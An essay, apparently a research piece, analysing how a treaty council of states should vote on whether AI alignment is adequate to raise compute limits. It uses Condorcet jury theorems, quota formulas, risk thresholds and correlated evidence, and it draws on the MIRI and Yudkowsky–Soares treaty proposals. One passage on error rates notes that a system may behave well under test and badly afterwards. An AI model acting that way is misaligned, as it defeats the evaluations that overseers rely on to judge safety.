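# Honest judgement and national interest in votes on whether AI is safe enough

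## What states would vote on, and two ways to read their votes

Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Most of these researchers expect the cap to rise one day, and some would leave that decision to a council of states. The main reason for a cap is doubt about alignment, which means making a very capable AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A council that raises the cap is therefore also judging alignment, and it has to do so by some kind of vote.

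Suppose a council of fifteen states must vote on a proposal to let developers train with ten times the computing power that the present limit allows. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) always have a seat, and the parties to the treaty elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Each member has one vote and must answer yes or no to the *adequacy question*: is alignment good enough for developers to scale up frontier training, the training of the most capable general-purpose models? The *quota* is the number of yes votes needed for approval. Under simple majority rule, it is eight if all fifteen members vote.

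### A fact, and a tolerance for risk

Part of the adequacy question is factual. Once the council has defined failure (for example, as developers losing control of a system trained under the new limit), whether alignment at that scale is adequate doesn't depend on what the members believe. They can't know the answer beforehand, so they have to work with probabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances cause human extinction. That figure covers AI development as a whole, and a council would want the same kind of estimate for the single step it is voting on.

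The rest of the question is how much risk to accept, and no estimate answers that. The council can go wrong in two ways. A *false approval* lets training scale up when alignment is inadequate; a *false refusal* blocks it when alignment is adequate, and the world forgoes medicines, growth and whatever else the better systems would have brought. Suppose a state counts a false approval as k times as bad as a false refusal, and thinks alignment is adequate with probability x. Approving then has an expected cost of k(1 − x), refusing has an expected cost of x, and the state prefers approval only if

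x > k / (k + 1).

The right-hand side is the state's *risk threshold*, q, the probability of adequacy above which it prefers to approve. A k of 9 gives a q of 0.9, and a k of 99 gives 0.99. Two governments with these thresholds that both put adequacy at 95% will vote on opposite sides, even if they agree on all the computer science. A state that thinks extinction is a million times worse than delay would need to be about 99.9999% confident of adequacy. No existing test could justify that confidence, so the state is in practice voting for a permanent ban.

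Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so their own threshold is above 0.9. Governments may well choose a different one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even if the parties appointed a council of experts to estimate the risk, a state could reject the result because it weighs mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts, or is more or less cautious than they are.

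*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, contrasts two positions on the related question of who has to prove what. Miotti and Wasil want developers to produce affirmative evidence of safety, while Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can step in. A council that keeps the old limit unless enough members vote yes has sided with Miotti and Wasil, perhaps without discussing the question.

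### What a state knows, and what its vote reveals

Each of the fifteen governments has some evidence of its own, such as tests by its national AI safety institute, intelligence about a foreign laboratory, or results that a company has shown it in confidence. We can simplify this evidence to one *signal*, which indicates either "safe" or "unsafe" and may be wrong. A state's *competence*, p, is the probability that its signal is correct.

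There are reasons not to assume that p is high. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which has stated that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Using a single p is also a simplification, because errors may be more likely in one direction than the other. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti argues that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model which passes may still be harmless. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help an amateur build a weapon.

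Several signals can also be wrong for the same reason. If eleven of the fifteen governments rely on the same evaluation report, and the report is mistaken, that one mistake makes all eleven signals wrong. Evidence that many voters share in this way is called *common evidence*.

A *sincere vote* is a vote for the option a state thinks best on its own evidence and a risk threshold that all members share, regardless of its national gain or what other states may do. An *informative vote* follows the state's signal, so others can infer the signal from the vote. A sincere vote is often not informative. Suppose a state starts at even odds on adequacy and has a competence of 0.8. A "safe" signal raises its estimate of adequacy to 0.8, and an "unsafe" signal lowers it to 0.2. If the shared threshold is 0.9, the state sincerely votes no in both cases, and the other fourteen learn nothing about its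 signal. If the threshold were 0.7, its sincere vote would follow its signal.

A vote is *pivotal* if it changes the outcome, given how the others voted. With a quota of eight, one state's vote is pivotal only when exactly seven of the other fourteen vote yes. The delegates will also talk before they vote. A delegate loses nothing by saying "Our scientists are satisfied", and if nobody can check the claim, it is *cheap talk*.

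### Pooled judgement or bargaining

On one view, a result of nine to six is an estimate of a fact. Condorcet took this view in his *Essai* of 1785, where he treated voters as fallible judges of a question that has a right answer and asked how often the majority would find it. A theorem on how likely a majority is to be right, given the voters' competence and independence, is called a *jury theorem*. Joshua Cohen gave the view its modern philosophical form in "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy" (1986). On Cohen's account, there is a standard of correctness independent of the vote, a vote expresses a belief about what meets that standard rather than a preference about what would suit the voter, and voters revise their beliefs in light of what others think.

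James Hawthorne defends a similar conception in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*. According to his theorems, a large majority is extremely likely to pick the better of two policies if voters are, on average, slightly better than chance at choosing, and if each votes on their own best judgement "rather than in alliance with a block or faction". A council of governments would find the second condition hard to meet because states routinely form alliances, and fifteen is also a small number of voters.

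The other view is that states vote according to what they expect to gain or lose. *National advantage* is what a state gains or loses from approval, whether or not alignment is adequate. A state whose companies lead the field may gain markets and military power from a higher limit, while a state that is behind may prefer a limit that keeps the leader from advancing. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so national advantage could affect how the two most important members vote. On this view, a nine-to-six vote shows that nine governments expected to gain from approval, or that somebody compensated them.

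The choice of reading affects how one should treat the result and the conduct of the members:

| | Vote as pooled judgement | Vote as bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| A margin of 14–1 instead of 8–7 | Stronger evidence about alignment | A wider coalition of winners |
| What the losing side should conclude | It may have misjudged the evidence | It lacked the votes |
| Trading a vote for chips or tariff cuts | Corrupts the estimate | Ordinary diplomacy, and it can compensate losers |
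| Who should hold the seats | Governments with good evidence | Governments with something at stake |

Real votes would mix honest judgement with national interest, and a ballot wouldn't show how much each contributed. A trailing state could vote no because of an "unsafe" signal, a high risk threshold, or a wish to slow down a rival. Even the state itself may not know which mattered most. The two readings are closer here than they would be in a vote on fishing quotas, though, because loss of control over a superhuman system would harm every member. Even a selfish government therefore has a reason to want the true answer. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the government thinks catastrophe is to begin with.

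### The voting clauses in the proposals

The fifteen-seat council comes from the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. *Article III* of the draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, this Executive Council and a technical secretariat under a Director-General.

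The clause on technical changes is the one that matters for the adequacy question. The secretariat proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguard protocols as needed to carry out Articles IV to X, which cover matters such as training limits, chip clusters, restricted research and inspections. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the computing thresholds for training, the size of the chip clusters that the treaty covers, and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. The Council is to decide matters of substance by consensus where possible. If it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, it votes, and it accepts the changes if a majority of members present and voting are in favour.

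"The changes" are the changes to definitions and protocols just described, though it is not quite clear whether the 24-hour clock covers all of them or only the emergency ones. The clause does not govern the choice of a Director-General, which takes two-thirds, or challenge inspections, which take a majority under a separate provision. It also does not explicitly mention the adequacy question. But a higher training limit is a change to a technical threshold, so the Council could apparently approve one by majority. The quorum is ten, so if only ten members attend, six votes can carry a change when all of them vote, and fewer can when some abstain.

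A failed vote can loosen the rules. If the Director-General lowers the training limit in an emergency and the Council then splits evenly, the stricter limit lapses and the looser one returns, so the cautious side needs a majority to keep the stricter limit.

*Article XIV* limits this power. A Council majority may change "specific definitions and implementation methods", but fundamental revisions to the purposes of the articles, or to the voting procedures, require an amendment, which all parties must accept with no negative votes. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A Council majority can therefore raise the limit modestly, while lifting it altogether would presumably require an amendment that any party to the treaty could veto. The two articles do not specify how large an increase must be to count as a change of purpose rather than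 a technical adjustment, so a government that expects to lose a majority vote will have every reason to argue that the proposed increase requires an amendment.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence, propose an agreement with similar mechanisms but a very different council. Its first members are the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of these two countries. The quota is then two out of two. Decisions that the Council itself initiates require consensus, and without it nothing changes. A technical body may adjust the training thresholds, but either member can veto the adjustment. Initially, the agreement bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps that a chip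 performs) and requires American and Chinese inspectors at the facility to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in writing. Either government can block a higher limit or let an emergency tightening lapse after thirty days.

Neither council seems designed mainly to pool judgements. One allocates seats by Security Council status and geography. Scher and colleagues, who propose the other, write openly that decision-making power follows geopolitical realities and that the design must accommodate the strategic interests of the two powers. Yet the conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions are largely factual. These include a field of alignment research with a record of solved problems going back years, and an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project, and leave the details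 open. Their design thus gives a mostly scientific question to two governments with a great deal to gain or lose from the answer. That may be the only arrangement either power would sign, but it makes the second reading hard to dismiss.

Other proposals put the decision elsewhere. Scholefield and colleagues want an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable, which moves the judgement closer to the people who run the tests. This also reverses the default, at least partly, because the institutes would act to stop a project, not to approve one as the fifteen-state council does. Among the proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the computing threshold. Cass-Beggs and co-authors would prohibit development above a level of "unacceptable risk"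 until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available. That is close to the adequacy question, though someone would still have to decide when the mechanisms were adequate.

### How earlier treaties end

Existing treaties offer little guidance on that decision. Finke surveyed the exit terms of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that becomes void as a whole when particular criteria are met. They mostly contain a time limit or a way for a single state to withdraw. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 ran for fifteen years, could be extended by five, and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date but had a similar withdrawal clause, which the United States used in 2002. The Washington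 Naval Treaty of 1922 let any one party end the agreement after about fourteen years, on two years' notice and without giving a reason.

No state in these cases had to show that the danger had passed. A government that invokes its supreme interests is making a claim about itself, and other governments may not accept it. Many parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal in 2003. The survey is small, and its finding concerns ending a treaty outright, which is different from raising a limit inside a treaty that stays in force. Finke calls the trigger for raising a limit a *relaxation condition*. A *termination condition* is the special case that ends the agreement for good.

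Finke's own recommendation postpones agreement on when to relax the limits. The limits would run for five years while a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to agree to those conditions. If they could not, they might extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke wants the parties' consent because some will believe more strongly in the risk than others, and a body acting alone could set conditions that are too lax or too strict. This reasoning has some merit, but requiring consent gives states that dislike the conditions a reason to hold out until the agreement expires. Finke also warns that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy any condition "irrespective of the intent behind it", and that other actors might try to keep the limits in place after safe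 development had become possible.

### Whether any body has this power today

No international body can approve or refuse an increase in the scale of frontier training. A footnote to Article III notes that nuclear treaty-makers could rely on an existing atomic energy agency, whereas an AI treaty would have to create its own. Reports up to late November 2026 mention no effort to create one.

The nearest thing is a dialogue between the United States and China. The two countries held a first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the Chinese state agency Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two countries had agreed to exchange views on AI risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents.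 The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

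Shared testing practices could improve the signals that both governments hold, but they would not give either government a vote on the other's training runs. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November produced one further understanding, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but it does not give either government such a vote. Bessent described the understanding on television, in remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included it.

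At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Donald Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports both remarks, and notes that Trump has argued against far-reaching international rules on the grounds that they could hold his country back in its race with China. That argument appeals to national advantage, and the government making it would hold a permanent seat on the fifteen-state council and a veto on the council of two.

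## How reliable an honest majority is, and where to set the quota

Suppose for now that national advantage plays no part and every state votes informatively, following its signal. Suppose also that the states err independently, so that one state's mistake makes another's no more likely. These assumptions make a council look more reliable than it would be in practice, because its members read many of the same reports and may have reasons to vote against their own evidence. Even in this best case, a simple majority is a poor rule for deciding whether AI is safe enough.

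### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem is about an odd number of voters, n, who choose between two options by simple majority. One option is correct, and each voter has the same probability p of choosing it, independently of the rest. If p is above one half (and short of certainty), the majority becomes more reliable with every pair of voters that joins, and its reliability approaches certainty as n grows. For a given n, the probability that the majority is right is

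P(n) = the sum, for j from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j),

where j is the number of voters who are right and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of n.

A large enough group is almost certain to reach the right majority decision because of the law of large numbers. Each vote is like tossing a coin slightly biased towards the truth, and over many votes the share of correct ones settles near p. If p is 0.6, that share is very unlikely to fall below one half. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, points out that mathematicians already knew this law in Condorcet's day. Condorcet's new contribution was to show that the majority is more likely to be right each time the group grows.

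To see why adding voters helps, suppose two join a group of five. They can change the result only if the five have split three to two and both newcomers side with the two. If each voter is right with probability p, the newcomers are p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one. At p = 0.6, they correct a wrong majority in 8.3% of cases and overturn a right one in 5.5%, so reliability rises from 68.3% to 71.0%.

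| Competence of each state | 1 state | 5 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.996 |

When fifteen states each have a competence of 0.7, their majority vote is wrong only 5% of the time, although each state alone is wrong 30% of the time. But a small drop in competence, from 0.7 to 0.6, makes the council's errors four times as common.

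If members' competence is below one half, the theorem implies that a majority is less reliable than a single member, and that it gets worse as the council grows. Fifteen states with a competence of 0.4 reach the right answer 21% of the time. We can't tell from the votes alone whether competence is above or below one half. Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, observe that if 60% of a large electorate votes one way, the theorem's assumptions imply an average competence of either 0.60 or 0.40. A nine-to-six vote on a council is equally ambiguous, and with so few voters it gives only a rough estimate of either figure.

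In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann note that a voter who learns that he is usually wrong can reverse his judgements, so systematic incompetence shouldn't last. But voters can only do this if they find out when they were wrong. A government that misjudges the weather finds out the next day, whereas nobody has a record of past verdicts on systems larger than any yet trained. In *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) considers the case where we have no evidence that voters are better than chance. He shows that if our beliefs about their competence centre on one half, the majority almost surely fails to approach certainty as voters are added. His result concerns endless sequences of voters, so it gives no figure for a council of fifteen, but it still leaves the burden of proof on anyone who claims that p is above one half.

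### When some states know more than others

The fifteen governments would not be equally competent. A few have well-funded AI safety institutes and access to the leading laboratories, and others would rely on a handful of officials. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members want the same thing but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. When errors are independent and neither answer is likelier at the outset, the rule that is most often right gives each voter a weight of

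w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and picks the side with more weight behind it. A voter with a competence of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, one with 0.6 has 0.41, and one with 0.5 has none, because that vote carries no information. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the rule counts the vote for the other side.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example with five voters whose probabilities of being right are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the two best voters, deciding alone, is right 90% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right only 87.7% of the time, because the three weaker voters can outvote the two stronger ones. Weighted voting is right 92.7% of the time. The two strong voters prevail whenever they agree, and when they disagree their weights cancel and the other three break the tie. The ranking of the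 three methods is the same on a council of fifteen with two members at 0.9 and thirteen at 0.6, where a simple majority is right about 88% of the time and a weighted one about 95%.

A voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence, so in principle a council could set the weights once and keep them as members come and go. But competences are hard to measure. Shapley and Grofman suggest looking at past accuracy or asking the voters to rate each other. A third method, which they credit to earlier work, is to see how often each voter agrees with the majority. For alignment, there is almost no record of past accuracy, flattery and grudges can distort peer ratings, and agreement with the majority is a good sign only if the majority is usually right. *Nitzan and Paroush's* rule also assumes that the competences are known exactly. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) shows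 that when they have to be estimated from data, no rule based on the estimates is optimal on a frequentist approach, which treats competences as fixed unknowns. Equal votes are best if competences are equal, and defensible if nobody can tell whose is higher.

### From the risk threshold to a quota

So far a false approval and a false refusal have counted as equally bad. If a council thinks a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, a majority that is right 95% of the time isn't nearly reliable enough, because it would approve one in twenty unsafe scale-ups. Such a council should require more yes votes than a simple majority, and the risk threshold q determines how many.

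Take n states, each with competence p, and let k now stand for the number of yes votes. Before the vote, the odds that alignment is adequate are even. A yes vote is p/(1 − p) times as likely if alignment is adequate as if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by that ratio, and a no vote divides them by it. After k yes votes and n − k no votes, the odds are

(p / (1 − p))^(2k − n).

The council should approve if these odds exceed q/(1 − q), which is simply the cost ratio behind the threshold. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the quota:

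2k − n > ln(q / (1 − q)) / ln(p / (1 − p)).

For fifteen states at p = 0.7, the right-hand side is 2.6 when q is 0.9, 5.4 when q is 0.99 and 8.2 when q is 0.999, which gives quotas of 9, 11 and 12 votes. In *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) derived the general rule of which this is a simple case. If the states differed in competence, the council would add up the weights of the yes votes, subtract those of the no votes, and approve if the difference exceeded ln(q/(1 − q)).

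The left-hand side, 2k − n, is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes, and only that margin matters. An eight-to-seven vote has a margin of one, so it supports adequacy exactly as strongly as one state's "safe" signal and leaves the probability at 0.7. The draft treaty's Executive Council could raise the training limit on an eight-to-seven vote. With the minimum attendance of ten, a six-to-four vote would leave the probability at 0.84.

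The two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose requires both the United States and China to agree, but two yes votes at p = 0.7 also give only a 0.84 probability that the verdict is correct. To reach 0.99, each government would need a competence of about 0.91. A veto protects each government from being outvoted, but it doesn't add to the evidence they have.

It also follows that the quota should not be a fixed fraction, such as two-thirds. For a q of 0.99 and a p of 0.7, fifteen states need 11 yes votes, or 73%, while all 193 members of the United Nations need only 100, or 52%. A council of five could not reach 0.99 even if it were unanimous. Lindner and Owen (2009) show in *Voting in Truth-Tracking Situations* that when signals are equally accurate in both directions, the required share falls towards one half as the number of voters grows. This again assumes independent errors.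 If errors are correlated, increasing the number of voters from 15 to 193 might add very little evidence.

### What caution costs

A higher quota reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. The table shows false approvals as a share of unsafe proposals and false refusals as a share of safe ones, for fifteen states at p = 0.7.

| Quota | Probability of adequacy if the vote just reaches the quota | False approvals | False refusals |
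|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | 5% | 5% |
| 9 | 0.93 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.986 | 0.4% | 28% |
| 11 | 0.997 | 0.07% | 48% |
| 12 | 0.9995 | 0.01% | 70% |

Raising the quota from 8 votes to 11 makes false approvals about seventy times rarer, but the council then refuses almost half of the safe proposals. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. If it is 99 times as bad, and a proposal is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the expected loss per vote is equivalent to about 2.5 false refusals with a quota of 8 and about 0.28 with a quota of 11. A quota of 12 would raise it to about 0.36.

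The council can also vote again after a refusal when it has better evidence, in which case a false refusal only causes a delay. But each new vote is another chance to approve by mistake. If alignment stayed inadequate and the council voted ten times, each time on fresh signals and ignoring the earlier results, the chance of at least one false approval would be 40% with a quota of 8 and 0.7% with a quota of 11. A government that wants approval can keep proposing it, so a treaty with a low quota should limit how often the council may vote again, or require it to count the earlier votes as evidence.

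These figures depend on the estimate of p. If the council sets its quota at 11 because it believes p is 0.7, but p is actually 0.6, the probability of adequacy after 11 yes votes is 0.945, not 0.997. At p = 0.6, a threshold of 0.99 requires 14 yes votes, and even a unanimous vote of 15 falls short of 0.999. At p = 0.7, a unanimous vote gives odds of about 330,000 to 1, which is still not enough for the state in the previous section that considers extinction a million times worse than delay.

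A single p also doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Suppose a state's tests clear a well-aligned system 90% of the time but also clear a badly aligned one 40% of the time, because a system can behave well under test and badly afterwards. The average accuracy is 0.75, for which the simple formula gives a quota of 10 at q = 0.99. But a "safe" signal from such tests is weaker evidence than an "unsafe" one, so the correct quota, on Lindner and Owen's more general formula, is 13. If the errors ran the other way, with tests clearing only 60% of well-aligned systems and 10% of badly aligned ones, the quota would be 7. The UK institute says that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, which suggests that alignment tests are closer to the first case. That is a reason to set the quota higher than the average accuracy implies.

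### Where the council starts

Even prior odds are a convenience. If the members think before the vote that adequacy has probability r, the formula becomes

2k − n > [ln(q / (1 − q)) + ln((1 − r) / r)] / ln(p / (1 − p)).

A pessimistic prior raises the quota. If r is 10%, the three quotas for fifteen states rise from 9, 11 and 12 to 11, 12 and 13. If r is 1%, they rise to 12, 13 and 15. An optimistic prior lowers the quota. If r is 90% and q is 0.9, the two terms cancel and a simple majority is enough.

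Pessimism about the facts and aversion to risk enter the formula in the same way. A government with a prior of 10% and a threshold of 99% wants a quota of twelve votes, and so does one with a prior of 1% and a threshold of 90%. Negotiators could therefore agree on twelve without agreeing on why, which may make a treaty easier to sign. But they then won't agree on how to change the quota when the evidence changes. Writing r and q down separately would avoid this. The prior should exclude evidence that the states will use in forming their signals, since the formula would otherwise count it twice.

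### Whether there is a true answer

All these calculations assume that the adequacy question has one correct answer. Critics of jury theorems often deny that political choices have correct answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite the economist Duncan Black and the political theorist David Miller for the suggestion that there is often no correct answer for voters to find. On this view, such choices are about values or preferences, so a majority cannot be right about them.

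The objection applies to the risk threshold, which no observation could settle, but not to the factual part of the adequacy question. Shapley and Grofman add that many apparent disagreements about ends are really about the consequences of a particular action. Two governments that both want to avoid losing control and to gain new medicines may still vote differently because they expect different results.

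The theorem can still be useful when the question involves values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorems require only a standard that is independent of the vote, and this can be one that a society constructed for itself before the decision. If the parties write a threshold of 0.99 into the treaty, the council can be wrong about whether a proposal meets it, even though the parties chose the threshold.

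In their encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann trace the practical problem to ambiguous questions, using the British referendum of 2016 as an example. Voters could be asked whether they *prefer* to remain in the European Union, which is a question about their wishes, or whether membership is *better* or *better for the UK*, which are two different questions of judgement. The ballot asked what the UK *should* do, which can mean any of these. "Should the council raise the training limit?" is ambiguous in the same way. One delegate could honestly answer according to what is better for the world, and another according to what is better for the national chip industry.

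### Estlund's disjunction problem

David Estlund's objection is that, even if there is a correct answer, voters may be no better than chance at finding it. Each option in a vote can be divided into more specific ones. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's reconstruction, a choice between a road bridge and a footbridge can become a choice between a two-lane road bridge with plants but no street lights and any other bridge. The first option is so specific that it seems unlikely even when it is correct, and in that case a voter's chance of choosing it falls below one half.

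Adequacy may be an option of this kind, because a system is adequately aligned only if it avoids every one of many possible failures. If each state runs ten independent checks, each 90% accurate, and receives a "safe" signal only if the system passes all ten, an adequate system will produce that signal only 35% of the time. A simple majority of fifteen states would then refuse an adequate system about 89% of the time, even if every state were honest and careful.

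Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the problem arises only when the options are very unequal in specificity, and that competence averaged over both possible answers can still be above one half. The reply is sound, but as the example shows, it helps this council less than changing the quota does. In the example, a system with exactly one fault passes all ten checks only 4% of the time, so each "safe" signal is strong evidence. If the council compares only no faults with exactly one fault, at even odds and with q at 0.99, the correct quota is five. False refusals then fall to about 36%, and false approvals happen about once in five thousand votes. Estlund's problem is a serious objection to simple majority rule, but a council can manage it if it knows how often its tests err in each direction. Still, few delegates would let five yes votes beat ten no votes on a question of extinction, and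 they would be right to refuse unless someone had measured those error rates.

### Wording the question

A precise question of the form "is the probability of X within Y years below Z?" deals with several of these problems at once. For the proposal before the fifteen states, it might read, "If developers train with ten times the computing power the present limit allows, is the probability that any of them loses control of a resulting system within five years below 1%?" The treaty would have to define loss of control, perhaps as a developer's failure to shut a system down within a day of deciding to. The question includes the threshold, so delegates no longer apply their own, and national gain is plainly irrelevant to the answer. X should be broad and Z should be a single cut-off, because asking about one particular kind of failure, or whether the risk is between 1% and 2%, would bring back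 Estlund's problem.

A probability is not a fact in quite the way that a loss of control is, so the correct answer is probably best understood as the one that all the members' evidence together supports. The question then has an answer, but it is a poor question to put to states that have not yet shared their evidence. At even prior odds and a competence of 0.7, one "safe" signal still leaves the risk at 30%, so every state that votes sincerely votes no. Even if all fifteen states held "safe" signals, which together would put the risk at about 1 in 330,000, the proposal would fail by fifteen votes to nil.

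The council can hold the vote after its members have pooled their evidence. If they won't pool it, the council needs a question that each state can answer from the evidence it has: "Does your own evidence make loss of control within five years less likely than our agreed starting estimate?" A yes then counts as a "safe" signal and a no as an "unsafe" one, as the quota formula requires. The question no longer includes Z, and the quota of eleven replaces the 1% threshold.

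## What shared evidence and shared experts do to a majority's reliability

The quota of eleven rests on the assumption that each of the fifteen states has a separate signal. But several governments would probably read the same developer's safety report, run the same tests and consult scientists who trained in the same departments. A small state might do none of this and copy a large state's vote. Each of these makes it more likely that states will be wrong at the same time.

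### How assessments become correlated

Dietrich and Spiekermann sort the common causes of votes into three groups. The first is shared evidence, such as a witness report that every juror hears. The second is whatever shapes people's perspective, including a shared language, concepts, methods and hypotheses. The third is conditions such as noise or heat, which have no bearing on the question but affect how well people judge it. On the fifteen-state council, the 24-hour deadline could be in the third group, because it would rush every delegation at once.

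Common causes, such as a shared report, usually make states' votes correct together or wrong together. If one state turns out to be right, the report it relied on was probably sound, so the other states that relied on it were probably right as well. A secret ballot stops one delegate's vote from influencing another's, but it can't correct a faulty report that both trust.

Evidence about a frontier model is especially likely to be shared, because there is only one model to test and its developer controls access to it. The developer also knows the most about how the model was trained, and national institutes may have to take its word for much of this. When several institutes test a model jointly, they share the version under test, the tasks and the scoring rules, along with any mistakes in them. If the United States and China share best practices for testing, as Bessent expects, each may get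 better evidence, but similar tests would also make their errors more alike.

Shared training among experts has the same effect. If American, Chinese and European researchers learned about alignment from the same papers, they will tend to overlook the same kinds of failure. Disagreement between these communities would help the council if it came from different evidence or methods, but much less if the scientists were repeating their governments' positions. States may also vote alike because their interests coincide, but that agreement reflects bargaining, and better evidence wouldn't change it.

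### The effective number of votes

Let r now stand for the average correlation between the correctness of two states' votes, instead of the prior probability. It is 0 if the states err independently, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The *effective number* of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of the number of correct votes. If n states, each with competence p, err independently, this variance is np(1 − p). A correlation of r between any two states' votes adds r·p(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of states, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent votes whose share of correct answers would vary just as much.

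Fifteen states whose votes have an average correlation of 0.1 have 6.3 effective votes. At a correlation of 0.2 they have 3.9, and at 0.5 they have 1.9. Adding members whose votes are just as correlated helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the average correlation. At an r of 0.2, all 193 members of the United Nations would have 4.9 effective votes.

Suppose the fifteen states form three blocs of five, and each bloc always votes alike because its members use the same assessment. The three assessments are independent, and each is right with probability 0.7. Of the 105 pairs of states, 30 are inside a bloc and perfectly correlated, so the average correlation r is 30/105, or about 0.29, and the effective number is exactly 3. The council's majority is right 78% of the time, the same as for a council of three independent states, compared with 95% if all fifteen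 judged independently.

An 11-vote quota loses more reliability. The yes votes can only number 0, 5, 10 or 15, so reaching eleven takes all three blocs. If alignment is inadequate, all three blocs are wrong with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. That is about forty times the 0.07% chance that at least eleven of fifteen independent states would be wrong. Raising the quota from 11 to 15 changes nothing, because the same three blocs would have to agree. If adequacy and inadequacy were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous yes vote raises the probability of adequacy to only 0.93, so no quota would meet a threshold of 0.99.

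The effective number measures how much the share of correct votes varies. It does not determine how often a majority is right, or how often it wrongly reaches a high quota. For example, suppose there are no blocs. In two cases out of seven, all fifteen states rely on one report that is right 70% of the time, and in the other five they have independent signals. The average correlation is again 2/7, so the effective number is still 3, but the results are quite different.

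| Fifteen states at p = 0.7 | Independent | Three blocs of five | One shared report in 2 cases out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority is right | 95% | 78% | 88% |
| False approvals, quota of 11 | 0.07% | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| False refusals, quota of 11 | 48% | 66% | 43% |

An occasional shared report harms a simple majority less than blocs do, but it harms a council with a high quota more, because a false report makes all fifteen members vote the wrong way. A council that fears false approvals should therefore ask how often all its members could be wrong at once, which the average correlation doesn't show.

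### The ceiling that common evidence sets

In the classical jury model, each additional voter brings new evidence about the truth. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) describes voters who all interpret the same evidence. The truth produces this evidence and affects the votes only through it. Each juror agrees more often than not with an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but doesn't know the truth. Any misreadings by jurors are independent of each other.

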